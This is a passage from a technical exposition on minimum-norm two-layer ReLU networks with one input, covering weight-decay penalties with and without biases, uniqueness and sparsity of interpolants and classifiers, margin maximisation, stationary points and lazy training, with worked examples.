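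With the five multipliers above, the sum for a right-facing unit with its kink at k is η(k), and left-facing units give the same value. (Ergen and Pilanci's network has no free affine term, but this does not change the minimum-norm fits of the example dataset.) Because η is straight between data points, it reaches its extremes at data points, so some optimal network has all its kinks there.

Ergen and Pilanci also identify when other kink positions are equally good. A right-facing unit with its kink between −1 and 0 is active at the last three data points, whose multipliers are −2, 3 and −1. These add up to zero, so the unit's sum stays at 1 wherever the kink is in the gap, and every position there is optimal. For one small dataset, they plot four functions with the same minimal objective value but different predictions.

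### When weight decay is not negligible

The multipliers also describe what happens when λ is not tiny and the fit misses the data slightly. A multiplier is the rate at which the lowest cost rises as we raise the corresponding y-value. Suppose the loss is half the sum of squared errors. Then weight decay moves each fitted value away from its target by λ times the multiplier, as long as λ is small enough to leave the signs unchanged. For the example dataset, the fitted values are

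1 − λ, λ, 2λ, 1 − 3λ and 1 + λ,

for λ up to 1/9. At λ = 0.1 they are 0.9, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 1.1, and the total curvature has dropped from 3 to 1.4.

Debarre and colleagues show that for a strictly convex loss like this one, all the optimal functions agree at the data points. Elsewhere, the problem is the same as exact interpolation of the adjusted values, so Hanin's procedure applies unchanged. At λ = 0.1 the signs are still +, + and −, and the larger penalty has narrowed the range of optimal fits at x = −0.5 to between −0.05 and 0.15. If λ is large enough, the only optimal function is the ordinary regression line.

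### The fits with the fewest kinks

Merging two bends saves a kink at no extra cost. Debarre and colleagues worked out how far this can go. Split the inner data points into runs of consecutive + signs or consecutive − signs, leaving out any zeros. A run of k points needs at least k/2 kinks, rounded up. The example dataset has a run of two points and a run of one, so the minimum is two kinks, at −0.5 and 1. With the free affine term, two hidden units are enough:

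−x − 1 + 2·max(0, x + 0.5) − max(0, x − 1).

Even the simplest fit is not always unique. If a run has an odd number of points, and at least three, one kink can move as long as the others adjust to it. The dataset with slopes 0, 1, 2 and 3 has a single run of three points. Its simplest fits have two kinks, which can be at 1 and 2.5, at 1.5 and 3, or at pairs of positions in between.

The algorithm that finds such a fit goes through the data at most twice. It computes the slope changes and then merges neighbouring kinks in pairs within each run. The merged kink's slope change is the sum of the two original changes, and its position is the average of the two original positions, weighted by those changes. If λ is not negligible, a numerical solver must first find the adjusted y-values, which is the slow part. With 50 data points, this step took about 200 milliseconds and merging took 2 milliseconds.

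Debarre and colleagues tried the method on 30 noisy samples of a function with two kinks. Exact interpolation needed 20 kinks even after all possible merging, compared with at most 28 for the linear spline. Allowing some misfit sharply reduced the number of kinks, but the number didn't always fall as λ grew, since one value of λ gave three kinks and a larger one gave six.

Weight decay itself does not select these simpler fits, because it gives the same penalty to one bend of size 2 as to two bends of size 1. A penalty on the sum of the square roots of the bend sizes would be lower for the single bend, at √2 against 2. *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* cites a general result of this type by Nakhleh and Nowak (2025), who showed that for suitable penalties with powers below 1, the global minimisers are the interpolating networks with the fewest units.

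### Beyond the outermost data points

With a free affine term, all the minimum-norm fits agree outside the data. They continue the first and last segments of the linear spline, so in the example dataset they all predict 2 at x = −3 and 1 at x = 3. Only the two outermost points on each side affect these predictions. If the two on one side are close together and noisy, the slope between them can be far off, and the fit keeps that slope everywhere beyond them.

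Without the free affine term, the cost of a function is the larger of its total curvature and the absolute value of its end-slope sum. Savarese and colleagues show that some linear spline is still optimal, but we now have to choose its slopes outside the data to minimize this cost. If the absolute value of the extended spline's end-slope sum is no larger than its total curvature, as in the example dataset, changing the outer slopes would only add curvature, so the minimum-norm fits are the same as before.

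The exception is data that rise or fall throughout without bending much. The extreme case is data on a straight line of slope s, where s is positive. The line itself costs 2s. If the fit instead has slope p on the far left and q on the far right, both between 0 and s, its total curvature is at least (s − p) + (s − q). The cost is then at least

max(2s − p − q, p + q),

which is smallest when p + q = s. The lowest possible cost is therefore s, half that of the line.

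For the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), one hidden unit is enough to achieve the minimum norm. Both max(0, x) and 1 − max(0, 1 − x) pass through the points and have norm 1. The first is level to the left of the data and keeps rising to the right, while the second keeps falling to the left and is level to the right. The straight line through the points has norm 2, so it is not a minimum-norm fit.

The penalty does not determine where the bend is, either. The function max(0, x + 10) − 10 also has a penalty of 1, and it follows the line as far left as x = −10. All minimum-norm fits are identical between the two data points, but at x = 3 they can predict anything from 1 to 3. This is the reverse of the example dataset, where the fits can differ in one gap but not outside the data.

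In less extreme cases, we only need to remove part of the outer slope. The linear spline of the example dataset plus 3x, with slopes 2, 3, 4 and 3, has a cost of 5 when we extend its outer segments. If we reduce the slope on the far left from 2 to 1, the total curvature rises from 3 to 4 and the end-slope sum falls from 5 to 4, so the cost is 4, the lowest possible. Reducing the slope on the far right from 3 to 2 gives the same cost. The lowest cost in such cases is the average of the extended spline's total curvature and the absolute value of its end-slope sum.

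### The set of optimal networks

Many parameter settings can produce the same optimal function. In *Exploring the loss landscape of regularized neural networks via convex duality*, Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci (2024) describe the structure of the set of optimal networks for a parameter norm that includes the hidden biases. They group hidden units by the data points at which they are active. At each data point, the units in a group are either all active or all inactive, so a unit's output there is linear in its hidden weight and bias once we absorb the size of the output weight into them. Training then becomes a convex problem with finitely many unknowns.

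For a strictly convex loss, the solutions form a polytope, a region with flat sides and corners. For each group and each sign of the output weight, an optimal network can use only one ratio of hidden weight to bias, which fixes the position of the kink. This is because two units with the same group and sign can merge by adding their weight-and-bias vectors. If the vectors point in different directions, their sum is shorter than their combined lengths, so merging lowers the norm. The solutions therefore differ only in how much weight each unit receives. When the biases carry no penalty, merging does not lower the norm, so kinks can move freely within an open gap.

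The width of the network determines how these solutions connect to one another. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with the points (−√3, 1) and (√3, 1), using half the squared error as the loss, a weight decay of 0.1, and no free affine term or output constant. The constant function 0.95 is optimal and needs only one unit, with hidden weight zero. A bowl-shaped function that needs two units is also optimal. It has a flat bottom at 0.475 and rises to 0.95 at both data points.

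A network with one unit can represent the constant but not the bowl. A network with two units can represent both, but every continuous path of parameters from one to the other passes through worse networks. With three units, the network can change gradually from the constant to the bowl while staying optimal throughout.

In general, the set of optimal networks is connected when there are more hidden units than data points. Any starting parameters can then be joined to any global minimum by a path along which the objective never increases, although gradient descent might not follow that path.

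The gap between the two functions in this example also grows without limit as x moves away from the data, since the constant stays at 0.95 and the bowl keeps rising. Penalising the biases therefore does not guarantee a unique fit. Boursier and Flammarion proved uniqueness for networks with one input when the biases are penalised and the network also has a free affine term.

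## What changes when the biases count towards the norm

Including the hidden biases in the parameter norm strongly affects the exact minimisers. Penalising the biases makes the minimum-norm interpolant unique in Boursier and Flammarion's theorem, and for some datasets this interpolant also has as few kinks as possible. *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* notes that practitioners have usually left the biases out of weight decay, and many people expect similar results either way.

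### Bends cost more further from the origin

The earlier rescaling argument still works when the norm includes the biases. Rescaling a unit by t multiplies its bias by t along with its hidden weight, so its share of the norm is

½(t²(w² + b²) + a²/t²) ≥ |a|·√(w² + b²),

with equality for the best t. For a kink at k, the right-hand side equals |a||w|·√(1 + k²), the size of the slope change times a factor that grows with distance from the origin. A slope change of 1 costs 1 at x = 0, about 1.41 at x = 1 and about 10.05 at x = 10.

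The free affine term makes the direction in which a unit faces irrelevant, so the second derivative again determines how much output weight is needed at each position. The representation cost is therefore

∫ √(1 + x²)·|f''(x)| dx,

where each kink counts as a point mass. Without the free affine term, Boursier and Flammarion's formula has a second part, which charges for the straight line in f.

The new weight excludes some functions. One is the earlier example that is 0 for negative x and x − ln(1 + x) for positive x, which has a penalty of 1 when the biases don't count. Its second derivative for positive x is 1/(1 + x)², and multiplying this by √(1 + x²) gives roughly 1/x for large x. The integral of 1/x grows without limit, so the penalty is now infinite.

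### Merging two kinks now saves something

A kink at position k in the gap between two neighbouring data points changes the slope by s. If the free affine term absorbs the rest, the kink adds nothing at the data points to its left and s(x − k) = sx − sk at those to its right. Its effect at the data points therefore depends only on s and sk. The vector (s, sk) has length |s|·√(1 + k²), which is exactly the kink's norm penalty.

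Two kinks in the same gap have the same effect at the data points as a single kink whose vector is the sum of their vectors. If both bend the function in the same direction, the merged kink lies between them. Its vector is shorter than the lengths of the original two added together, so merging always lowers the norm.

If the two kinks bend in opposite directions, their merged position may fall outside the gap. We can then merge one kink with just enough of the other to put the result on a data point, which also lowers the norm. A minimum-norm interpolant therefore has at most one kink per gap, if we count a kink on a data point as part of the gap to its right.

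The three fits to the example dataset below differ only between x = −1 and x = 0, and all have a kink at x = 1, where the slope decreases by 1.

| Fit between −1 and 0 | Total curvature | Cost with penalised biases |
|---|---|---|
| Level, with kinks at −1 and 0 | 3 | 2√2 + 1 ≈ 3.83 |
| Parabola x(x + 1) | 3 | 3.71 |
| One kink at −0.5 with slope change 2 | 3 | √5 + √2 ≈ 3.65 |

The fit with one kink at −0.5 has the lowest cost of all interpolants.

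### Choosing one slope at a time

With at most one kink per gap, we can describe a candidate by its slope just to the left of each data point. Suppose a gap runs from x to x′, the linear spline has slope d there, and the candidate arrives at the two points with slopes s and s′. For the candidate to pass through both points, s and s′ must lie on opposite sides of d or both be equal to it. The slope change is s′ − s, and the position of the kink follows from the height the function has to gain. The cost of the gap is

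√((s′ − s)² + (x′(s′ − d) − x(s − d))²),

where the second bracket is the slope change multiplied by the kink's position.

Boursier and Flammarion find the best slopes by dynamic programming, working backwards from the last data point. For a given data point, let C(s) be the lowest cost of fitting all the points to its right if the function arrives at it with slope s. At the last point, C is zero. At every earlier point, C(s) is the minimum over s′ of the cost of the next gap plus C(s′) at the next point. Once we have C for every point, we can choose the best slopes from left to right.

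In the example dataset, only the slope s on arrival at x = 0 is free to vary, and it can be anything from 0 to 1. The remaining three gaps contribute √((s + 1)² + 1), 1 − s and √2 to the norm. Their sum falls steadily from 3.83 at s = 0 (the linear spline) to 3.65 at s = 1, where the second kink disappears.

For larger datasets, Boursier and Flammarion compute the solution on a grid of slopes. The grid can be small because the best slope at each data point lies between those of the two adjoining segments of the linear spline, except when the origin lies between the two outermost points on one side, as explained below. Outside that exception, the solution is one of the fits in Hanin's description. These all have the same total curvature, so the weight only affects which of them is the solution. In one of their examples, the linear spline has seven kinks and the solution has four, the fewest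 possible.

### Why only one function is left

Boursier and Flammarion prove uniqueness by showing that each step of the dynamic programme has a single best slope. The merging argument gives a shorter proof. If two different interpolants both had the minimum cost, their average would too, so the average could have at most one kink per gap. If both functions bend in the same gap, they must therefore bend at the same place.

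The difference between the two functions is then zero at every data point and has at most one kink per gap. A kink between the two outermost points on one side can lower the cost only if the origin lies between them. With three or more points, the origin cannot lie in both end gaps, so we can start from one that does not contain it. The difference is zero throughout that gap. A single kink in the next gap would make the difference nonzero at the following data point, so that gap has no kink either. The same reasoning applies to each gap in turn, so the two functions are identical.

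Kim and colleagues show that this uniqueness depends on having a single input and a free affine term as well as on the bias penalty. For two inputs, they construct data with several minimum-norm interpolants, even when the other conditions hold. For one input without the free affine term, they construct infinitely many datasets of every size from two points upwards, each with a continuum of minimum-norm interpolants. In a five-point example, networks with ten hidden units trained by gradient descent learned different members of the continuum. Some of these functions have as many kinks as there are data points, which is always more than the smallest possible number. However, Kim and colleagues conjecture that such datasets have measure zero, meaning that randomly drawn data would almost never produce one.

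Uniqueness does not guarantee few kinks either. *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions* (2024) studies networks with one input and several outputs. Their minimum-norm interpolant is almost always unique, but it is the linear spline, which generally has more kinks than necessary.

### Moving the data can change the shape of the fit

Total curvature does not depend on where the data are, so with free biases, shifting all the points along the x-axis simply shifts the set of minimum-norm fits. The weight √(1 + x²) removes this translation invariance. To see the effect, return to the five points one unit apart with heights 0, 0, 1, 3 and 6, whose linear spline has slopes 0, 1, 2 and 3. If the middle point is at x = c, the only open choice is the slope m at that point, and the cost is

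√(m² + (cm − 1)²) + √((3 − m)² + (c(3 − m) + 1)²).

It is smallest when m = 3/2 + c/(1 + c²).

| Position c of the middle point | Slope m there | Kinks, relative to the middle point | Height half a unit to the left | Height half a unit to the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −1 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1.5 | −0.67 and 0.67 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.5 and 1 | 0 | 2 |

The same five points thus lead to different predictions depending on where we put x = 0. Whether this is a drawback depends on the application. Boursier and Flammarion cite work by Nacson and colleagues (2022) in which data not centred at zero helped a simpler kind of network learn the relevant features.

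Shifting the example dataset doesn't change the shape of the learned function, since the slopes on either side of the one open gap already determine the merged kink. But merging reduces the norm by much less after a shift: the reduction falls from 0.18 to 0.0003 if we move the data ten units to the right. Far from the origin, √(1 + x²) is almost equal to |x|, and with the weight |x|, merging two kinks on the same side of the origin doesn't reduce the norm at all. Training would have to minimise the objective very precisely to find the unique solution for data that far out.

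### When the unique fit has the fewest kinks

A run of k inner data points at which the linear spline bends in the same direction needs at least k/2 kinks, rounded up. Boursier and Flammarion prove that the minimum-norm interpolant achieves this minimum if no six consecutive data points are in strictly convex or strictly concave position. Six such points contain a run of four inner points, so the condition allows runs of up to three. Data from a piecewise-linear function can easily meet this condition, but data sampled densely from a smooth curve usually do not.

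Six points are enough for the result to fail:

(−2.5, 3), (−1.5, 1), (−0.5, 0), (0.5, 0), (1.5, 1) and (2.5, 3).

Two kinks can fit them, at −1 and 1, each with slope change 2. This fit has norm 4√2, or about 5.66. Three kinks, at −4/3, 0 and 4/3, with slope changes 1.2, 1.6 and 1.2, lower the norm to 5.6. A kink at the origin adds so little to the norm that adding one there and making the outer two smaller reduces the total. Boursier and Flammarion plot a similar counterexample and give an exact condition for runs of four inner points. They found no simple condition for longer runs. For random data with 35 points in convex position, the minimum-norm interpolant rarely had the minimum of 17 kinks, and the number seemed able to come close to the trivial upper limit of 34.

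The theorem also needs a condition on the position of the origin, which Boursier and Flammarion do not state. For example, the origin lies between the two leftmost of the points (−2, 0), (2, 0), (3, 1) and (4, 3). The only fit with one kink bends at 2.5 and has a norm of 5.39, but a fit with slopes −0.6, 1 and 2 and kinks at 0.5 and 3 has a norm of only 4.95. The theorem holds if the origin is not between the two leftmost points or between the two rightmost points. *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* includes a similar assumption in its theorem on classifiers, for which penalised biases always give a unique solution with the fewest kinks.

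### Two hundred hidden units, with and without the bias penalty

To see whether trained networks show the difference, Boursier and Flammarion trained a network with 200 hidden units on a small dataset, using a weight decay of 10⁻³. They drew all initial parameters from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/√200 (about 0.07). The network had no free affine term, so it did not quite match the theorem.

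With the biases in the penalty, the trained function had two kinks, the smallest number that could fit the data. Many hidden units were active, but their kinks had gathered in the same few places. With the biases left out, the kinks were scattered, so the function was almost smooth near x = −0.5, and it had an additional clear kink at x = 0. Adding a free affine term did not change the result for penalised biases, but for unpenalised biases it replaced the clear kink at 0 with a smoother bend.

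The contrast disappeared when the initial parameters were small, because both versions produced few kinks. Boursier and Flammarion attribute this to an implicit bias of gradient descent. Gradient descent updates weights and biases in the same way, so it may keep both small even if the explicit penalty covers only the weights. This would explain why practitioners see little difference between the two conventions. However, the experiment used a single toy dataset and does not establish whether gradient descent tends to produce few kinks when there is no penalty.

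### A more direct way to get few kinks

Penalising the biases reduces the number of kinks only as a side effect. Nakhleh and Nowak (2025), in *Global Minimizers of ℓᵖ-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks*, leave the biases free and replace the sum of the products |a||w| with

|a₁w₁|ᵖ + … + |aₙwₙ|ᵖ, for some p between 0 and 1.

When all the kinks are in different places, this penalty is the sum of the slope changes, each raised to the power p. Like the square-root penalty mentioned earlier, it is lower when kinks merge, and this holds even far from the origin. Shifting the data shifts the solution by the same amount without changing its shape.

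Nakhleh and Nowak show that every minimiser for such a p also has the smallest possible total curvature and at most N − 2 kinks for N data points. Within a run of inner points that bend the same way, only the slopes at some of those points can vary, each between the slopes of the two adjoining spline segments. The penalty is a strictly concave function of these slopes, so it is smallest when each is at an end of its range, which leaves finitely many candidates. As p approaches 0, the penalty approaches the number of kinks, and when p is below a threshold that depends on the data, the minimiser has the fewest kinks possible.

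For the six points above, the fit with two kinks has the lowest penalty for every p between 0 and 1. For the five points with slopes 0, 1, 2 and 3, the slope at the middle point must be either 1 or 2. Both choices give one bend of size 1 and one of size 2, so they tie. This is consistent with Nakhleh and Nowak's uniqueness theorem, which states that for all but finitely many p, any two minimisers have the same set of slope-change sizes.

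A penalty on the number of kinks alone would allow slope changes of any size, whereas the minimisers for p between 0 and 1 are never steeper than the linear spline. The main drawback is that nobody knows an efficient way to compute the threshold for p. The proof suggests a method, but it requires checking exponentially many candidates. If no more than two consecutive inner points bend the spline in the same direction, any p below 1 works.

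The guarantee also concerns global minimisers, which training may not reach. Nakhleh and Nowak trained networks with 80 hidden units for 100,000 passes over the points (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (3, 0). The simplest fit to these points has three kinks. Their algorithm repeatedly replaces the penalty with a weighted sum of absolute values, giving larger weights to units that are already small, which shrinks them towards zero. With p = 0.4 it found the three-kink fit. With p = 0.7 and p = 1, one unnecessary small unit remained, although for p = 0.7 the three-kink fit is the only minimum-norm interpolant. Standard training, with or without weight decay, left far more units active.

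## Minimum-norm classifiers on a line

In classification, each example has a label y of 1 or −1, and the sign of the network's output f(x) is its prediction. The margin of an example is y·f(x), which is positive when the prediction is correct. Instead of an exact fit, we now require

y·f(x) ≥ 1 at every training point.

A minimum-norm classifier is a function that meets this requirement with the lowest representation cost. It can take any value of at least 1 at a point labelled 1, and any value of at most −1 at a point labelled −1. The margin of 1 only sets the scale, since requiring a margin of 2 would double the optimal functions and their representation cost without changing any prediction.

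### How logistic loss leads to margin constraints

The logistic loss of an example with margin q is ln(1 + e^(−q)), which is positive for every q and approaches zero only as q grows. Once a network classifies every example correctly, scaling up its output lowers the loss further. As *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) explains for linear models, no parameter setting reaches the lowest possible loss, so the parameters grow without limit. Only their direction, meaning the ratios between them, can converge.

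For large margins the loss is close to e^(−q), so the examples with the smallest margins contribute most of it. An example with margin 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much loss as one with margin 20. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that, for linear classifiers, gradient descent converges to the direction that maximizes the smallest margin relative to the length of the parameter vector. Convergence is very slow, which is one reason to keep training after the training error has reached zero.

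The argument extends to networks whose output scales with their parameters. If a network has one hidden layer and neither an output constant nor a free affine term, multiplying all its parameters by t multiplies its output by t². Suppose such a network has smallest margin m and parameter norm P, where the norm now includes the hidden biases. Dividing every parameter by √m gives a network with smallest margin 1 and norm P/m. Maximising m/P is therefore the same as finding a minimum-norm classifier with penalised biases.

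Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as its steps become infinitely small. Once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every prediction is correct, a smoothed version of this margin ratio never decreases, and it rises whenever the direction of the parameters changes. Because the smoothed ratio has an upper limit, the direction must at times hardly change, and at those times the parameters nearly satisfy the conditions for a stationary point of the minimum-norm problem. At a stationary point (also called a KKT point), to first order, no small change to the parameters lowers the norm without also lowering a margin that is exactly 1.

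This left open whether the direction converges, and Lyu and Li constructed a smooth function for which it circles forever. *Directional Convergence and Alignment in Deep Learning* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2020) proved that the direction converges for ReLU networks trained by gradient flow. Lyu and Li's proof for the discrete steps of ordinary gradient descent requires a smoother activation than the ReLU.

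Training can also take a very long time to approach the limit. With one hidden layer, the length of the parameter vector grows only like the square root of the logarithm of training time. When Lyu and Li trained image classifiers on MNIST with a constant step size, the normalised margin was still rising after 10,000 passes over the data. Increasing the step size as the loss fell made the margin rise much faster and brought the loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰.

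A stationary point need not have minimum norm. *On the Effective Number of Linear Regions in Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Safran, Vardi and Lee, 2022) gives an example with two points, x = −4 and x = 4, both labelled 1. The network has two hidden units. One starts as the constant 1, and the other starts with all its parameters at zero. The zero unit receives no gradient, so the network stays constant in x and converges in direction to a stationary point with norm 1. The function |x|/4 also has margin 1 at both points, but its norm is ½.

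Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, showed a stronger result for infinitely wide networks. Under technical conditions on the initialisation and on convergence, gradient flow reaches the global solution of a convex maximum-margin problem.

### Only the points next to a label change matter

In *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification*, Drabik, Lewis and colleagues describe every minimum-norm classifier with finitely many straight pieces. Their description divides the data into runs of neighbouring points with the same label. A run is intermediate if it is neither the first nor the last. When the norm excludes the hidden biases, the minimum-norm classifiers are exactly the functions that

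- equal the label, 1 or −1, at both points next to every label change, and
- bend only within intermediate runs, downwards if the label is 1 and upwards if it is −1.

To see why, suppose the label changes from −1 to 1 across a gap of width d. The function has to rise by at least 2, so its slope must reach at least 2/d. If the label then changes back across a gap of width d′, the slope must fall to −2/d′ or below. The total curvature is therefore at least the sum of 2/d + 2/d′ over all pairs of successive label changes. A function reaches this bound only if its slope never exceeds 2/d around the rising gap, which forces a straight line from exactly −1 to exactly 1. Between the two gaps, the slope must fall from 2/d to −2/d′ without ever increasing, and it must not change before the first label change or after the last.

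Drabik and colleagues illustrate their results with the points (−2, 1), (−1, −1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). The label changes across gaps of width 1, 2 and 1, so the slopes are −2, 1 and −2. Each intermediate run is a single point, so the function must bend at that point. The slope changes by 3 at each bend, which gives a norm of 3 + 3 = 6.

A longer run allows some choice. Take the points

(−4, 1), (−3, −1), (−2, −1), (−1, −1), (1, 1) and (2, −1).

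The slopes at the label changes are again −2, 1 and −2, and the total change in slope is again 6. Between x = −3 and x = −1, the function can follow any convex curve that leaves (−3, −1) with slope at least −2 and arrives at (−1, −1) with slope at most 1. Its value at x = −2 can be anything from −2 to −1. The point (−2, −1) does not affect which functions are optimal, because a convex curve that equals −1 at both ends cannot rise above −1 in between. The optimal functions are those that Hanin's procedure gives for exact interpolation of the other five points.

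The theorem assumes at least three label changes. The function then has a kink at the bottom of a dip, where its value is negative, and another at the top of a peak, where its value is positive. These two kinks make a free affine term unnecessary. If all units face away from the kink in the dip, they produce the function minus its value there, with a norm equal to the total curvature. The same construction works for the kink in the peak. Since the two subtracted values have opposite signs, some weighted average of the two networks cancels them and gives the original function with the same norm.

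### One bend per run when the biases count

When biases are penalised, the norm weights a kink at x by √(1 + x²), and merging two kinks in the same run again lowers the norm. Drabik and colleagues prove that the minimum-norm classifier is then unique and has exactly one kink in each intermediate run, where the lines through the neighbouring label changes meet. In the six-point dataset, this kink is at −7/3. No correct classifier can have fewer kinks, because the slope must change sign in every intermediate run. The result confirms, for classification, a uniqueness conjecture of Boursier and Flammarion.

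The unnecessary kinks that can appear in regression cannot occur here. They occur only when at least four consecutive inner points have bends in the same direction, and for a classifier only the first and last points of each run matter.

The uniqueness theorem also requires the first two runs to lie to the left of x = 0 and the last two to the right. Otherwise, the minimum-norm function can differ from the one the theorem describes. For the points (−2, −1), (2, 1), (3, −1) and (4, 1), the function described by the theorem bends at 2 and 3 and has norm 18.24. Another function rises with slope 3 to a height of 5 at x = 0, then falls with slope −2 through (2, 1) and bends only once more, at 3. Its norm is 17.65. Its bend at the origin is twice as large as the bend at 2 that it replaces, but a bend at the origin adds so much less to the norm per unit of slope change that the total is still lower.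 The requirement is unnecessary when the biases are not penalized.

### Stationary points with too high a norm

Gradient flow is only guaranteed to reach a stationary point, which may not be a global minimum. Drabik and colleagues prove that with a free affine term, every stationary point of the constrained problem is a global minimum, at any width and under both bias conventions. This result does not hold without the affine term. For their four-point dataset with free biases, networks with four hidden units have stationary points with norms of 7 and 11, although the minimum is 6.

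| Kinks | Slopes from left to right | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| −1, 1 | −2, 1, −2 | 6 |
| −3, −1, 1, 3 | −2.5, −2, 1, −2, −2.5 | 7 |
| −3, −1, 1, 3 | 0.5, −2, 1, −2, 0.5 | 11 |

All three functions are identical between −3 and 3. The extra norm comes from two bends, which could be anywhere beyond the outermost data points.

In the network with norm 11, all four units face the centre. Between −1 and 1 the two inner units add up to 6x, but the function there has to be x. The outer units are active at every data point, where they only supply the missing −5x. Shrinking the outer units alone would violate the margin constraints. The norm would be lower if part of the inner units' output weight faced outwards, but a unit can turn round only if its hidden weight passes through zero. Drabik and colleagues report that these stationary points are local minima, so small changes cannot lower the norm. In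 the network with norm 7, the inner units face outwards and the outer ones supply the line x.

An unpenalized affine term can provide either line without adding to the norm, so the outer units can shrink to zero. The difference also affects predictions, because the function with norm 11 crosses zero again at x = −9 and x = 9 and assigns the opposite label to all points further out.

Penalising the biases does not remove the problem. In an eight-point example without the affine term, Drabik and colleagues find a stationary network with kinks at −0.5 and 0.5, whereas the minimum-norm classifier has a single kink at 0. The penalty is 4.47 for the two-kink network and 4 for the single-kink one. The same convention applies to gradient flow without weight decay, so Lyu and Li's theorem does not rule out a similar outcome there.

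To see how often training gets stuck, Drabik and colleagues ran 6,000 experiments on random datasets, using a weak penalty and Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. They compared the final objective with the exact minimum, counting only runs that classified all the training data correctly. Training consistently reached or came close to the minimum when the network had a free affine term. Without one, the best runs reached the minimum, but the average objective usually remained well above it. Penalising the biases typically led to fewer kinks, as the theorem predicts.

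### Weak regularisation leaves fewer functions

When the biases are free, weight decay with a tiny λ rules out most of the solutions to the minimum-norm problem. For the six-point dataset, all three functions below are minimum-norm classifiers with free biases, and they differ only between −3 and −1.

| Kinks between −3 and −1 | Value at x = −2 | Total curvature | Cost with penalised biases | Possible limit of weak weight decay with free biases |
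|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 and −1 | −1 | 6 | 11.98 | No |
| −2.5 and −2 | −2 | 6 | 11.864 | Yes |
| −7/3 | −2 | 6 | 11.858 | Yes |

Function values of −1 and −2 both satisfy the constraint at x = −2, but logistic loss always decreases as the margin grows. Lowering the function at x = −2 does not raise its total curvature, so a minimiser of the regularised loss must be as low there as the neighbouring lines allow. This holds for every positive λ, however small, so it also holds in the limit λ → 0.

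Drabik and colleagues prove the general rule for all λ below an explicit bound, which is about 0.0019 for these six points if the loss is averaged over the data. Within each intermediate run, all the kinks must lie between the same two neighbouring data points. Sampling a run more densely narrows this interval and brings the function closer to having a single sharp bend. With penalised biases, each run already has only one kink, so weak regularisation rules out no further functions.

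For small λ, the outputs at the points next to label changes are also unique, although they generally differ from 1 and −1. We have to divide the function by its smallest margin before comparing it with a minimum-norm classifier. With a free affine term, a stationary point of the regularised loss is again a global minimum if it classifies all the data correctly.

### How many pieces gradient flow can leave

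Safran and colleagues had already shown that if the labels change r times, a network at a stationary point has at most 32r + 67 straight pieces, however wide it is. The stationary point need not be a global minimum. The bound applies when the biases are penalised and there is no free affine term, which is the setting that gradient flow leads to.

The stationarity conditions show why extra width does not add pieces. Each data point has a multiplier, which is zero unless its margin is exactly 1. A unit's hidden weight w is its output weight times the sum of multiplier times label times x over the data points where the unit is active. Its bias b is its output weight times the sum of multiplier times label over the same points. The unit's kink is at −b/w, where the output weight cancels, so units that are active at the same data points share a kink (a kink exactly on a data point needs separate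 treatment). Safran and colleagues show that each run can contain only a limited number of different kinks.

The general bound for r label changes is 32r + 67 pieces. For three label changes this gives 163, while the minimum-norm classifier has three. Drabik and colleagues reduce the bound to r, but only for global minima or for networks with a free affine term. Lyu and Li's theorem does not cover the affine term, because multiplying all the parameters by t multiplies that term by t and the rest of the output by t². The 32r + 67 bound therefore still matters for training without weight decay.

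Safran and colleagues also prove that gradient flow trains the network far enough for the bound to apply. This requires large initial hidden weights, small initial output weights and a width roughly inversely proportional to the length of the shortest interval with a constant label. The kinks hardly move while the network learns to classify the data, and gradient flow effectively discards the redundant units only afterwards.

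### Reading training points off the classifier

A minimum-norm classifier f equals exactly 1 or −1 at the training points next to label changes, so one can locate these points from f alone. Drabik and colleagues give a simple procedure that doesn't use the network's parameters. It finds every x at which f(x) is 1 or −1 and discards those around which f is constant. Every remaining x is a training input.

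The procedure recovers all four inputs of the four-point dataset and five of the six inputs of the six-point dataset, missing x = −2, which is in the middle of a run. In general, it finds the last input of the first run, the first input of the last run, and both ends of every intermediate run. An earlier attack by Smorodinsky, Vardi and Safran guarantees only that at least a quarter of the points it extracts are training inputs, but it works for any local minimum with penalised biases. The exact procedure needs a global minimum, or a stationary point if there is a free affine term. It also assumes that the constraints hold exactly, but after training with a positive λ, the outputs at the revealing points are generally not 1 or −1.

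## How the initial weights set the penalty when hidden units barely move

Gradient descent without weight decay also ends at one exact fit, and in a very wide network the initial weights determine which one. In lazy training, where each parameter hardly moves, the kinks stay close to where they started, and the penalty for bending the function is smaller where there are more kinks. The penalty is on squared curvature, so the learned functions are smooth.

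### Only the output weights matter

In the standard parametrisation, the hidden weights and biases start at sizes that do not depend on the width n, the output weights start at about 1/√n, and all parameters share one learning rate.

A small change in an output weight changes the network's output in proportion to max(0, wx + b), which is of order 1. A small change in an active unit's hidden weight changes the output in proportion to ax, which is only about 1/√n. Gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to its effect on the output. The hidden weights therefore move about 1/√n as far as the output weights, and the same movement has about 1/√n the effect, so the hidden layer contributes only about 1/n as much to the fit. Each output weight also moves only about 1/n, because n such movements together are enough to change the function substantially.

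Jin and Montúfar prove that training all the parameters and training only the output weights give functions that differ by at most a multiple of 1/√n. In their experiment, the gap shrank faster, roughly as 1/n^1.5.

If the hidden layer stays fixed, the network's output is linear in the output weights. Gradient descent then ends at the exact fit nearest to its starting point, as in the earlier two-parameter example, so it minimises the sum of the squared changes in the output weights. As Jin and Montúfar point out, the total-curvature penalty does not carry over to training without weight decay, because these changes are measured from initial weights that are not close to zero. Starting all the weights near zero would not make the two penalties equal either, since the network might then no longer train lazily.

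### From squared weight changes to squared curvature

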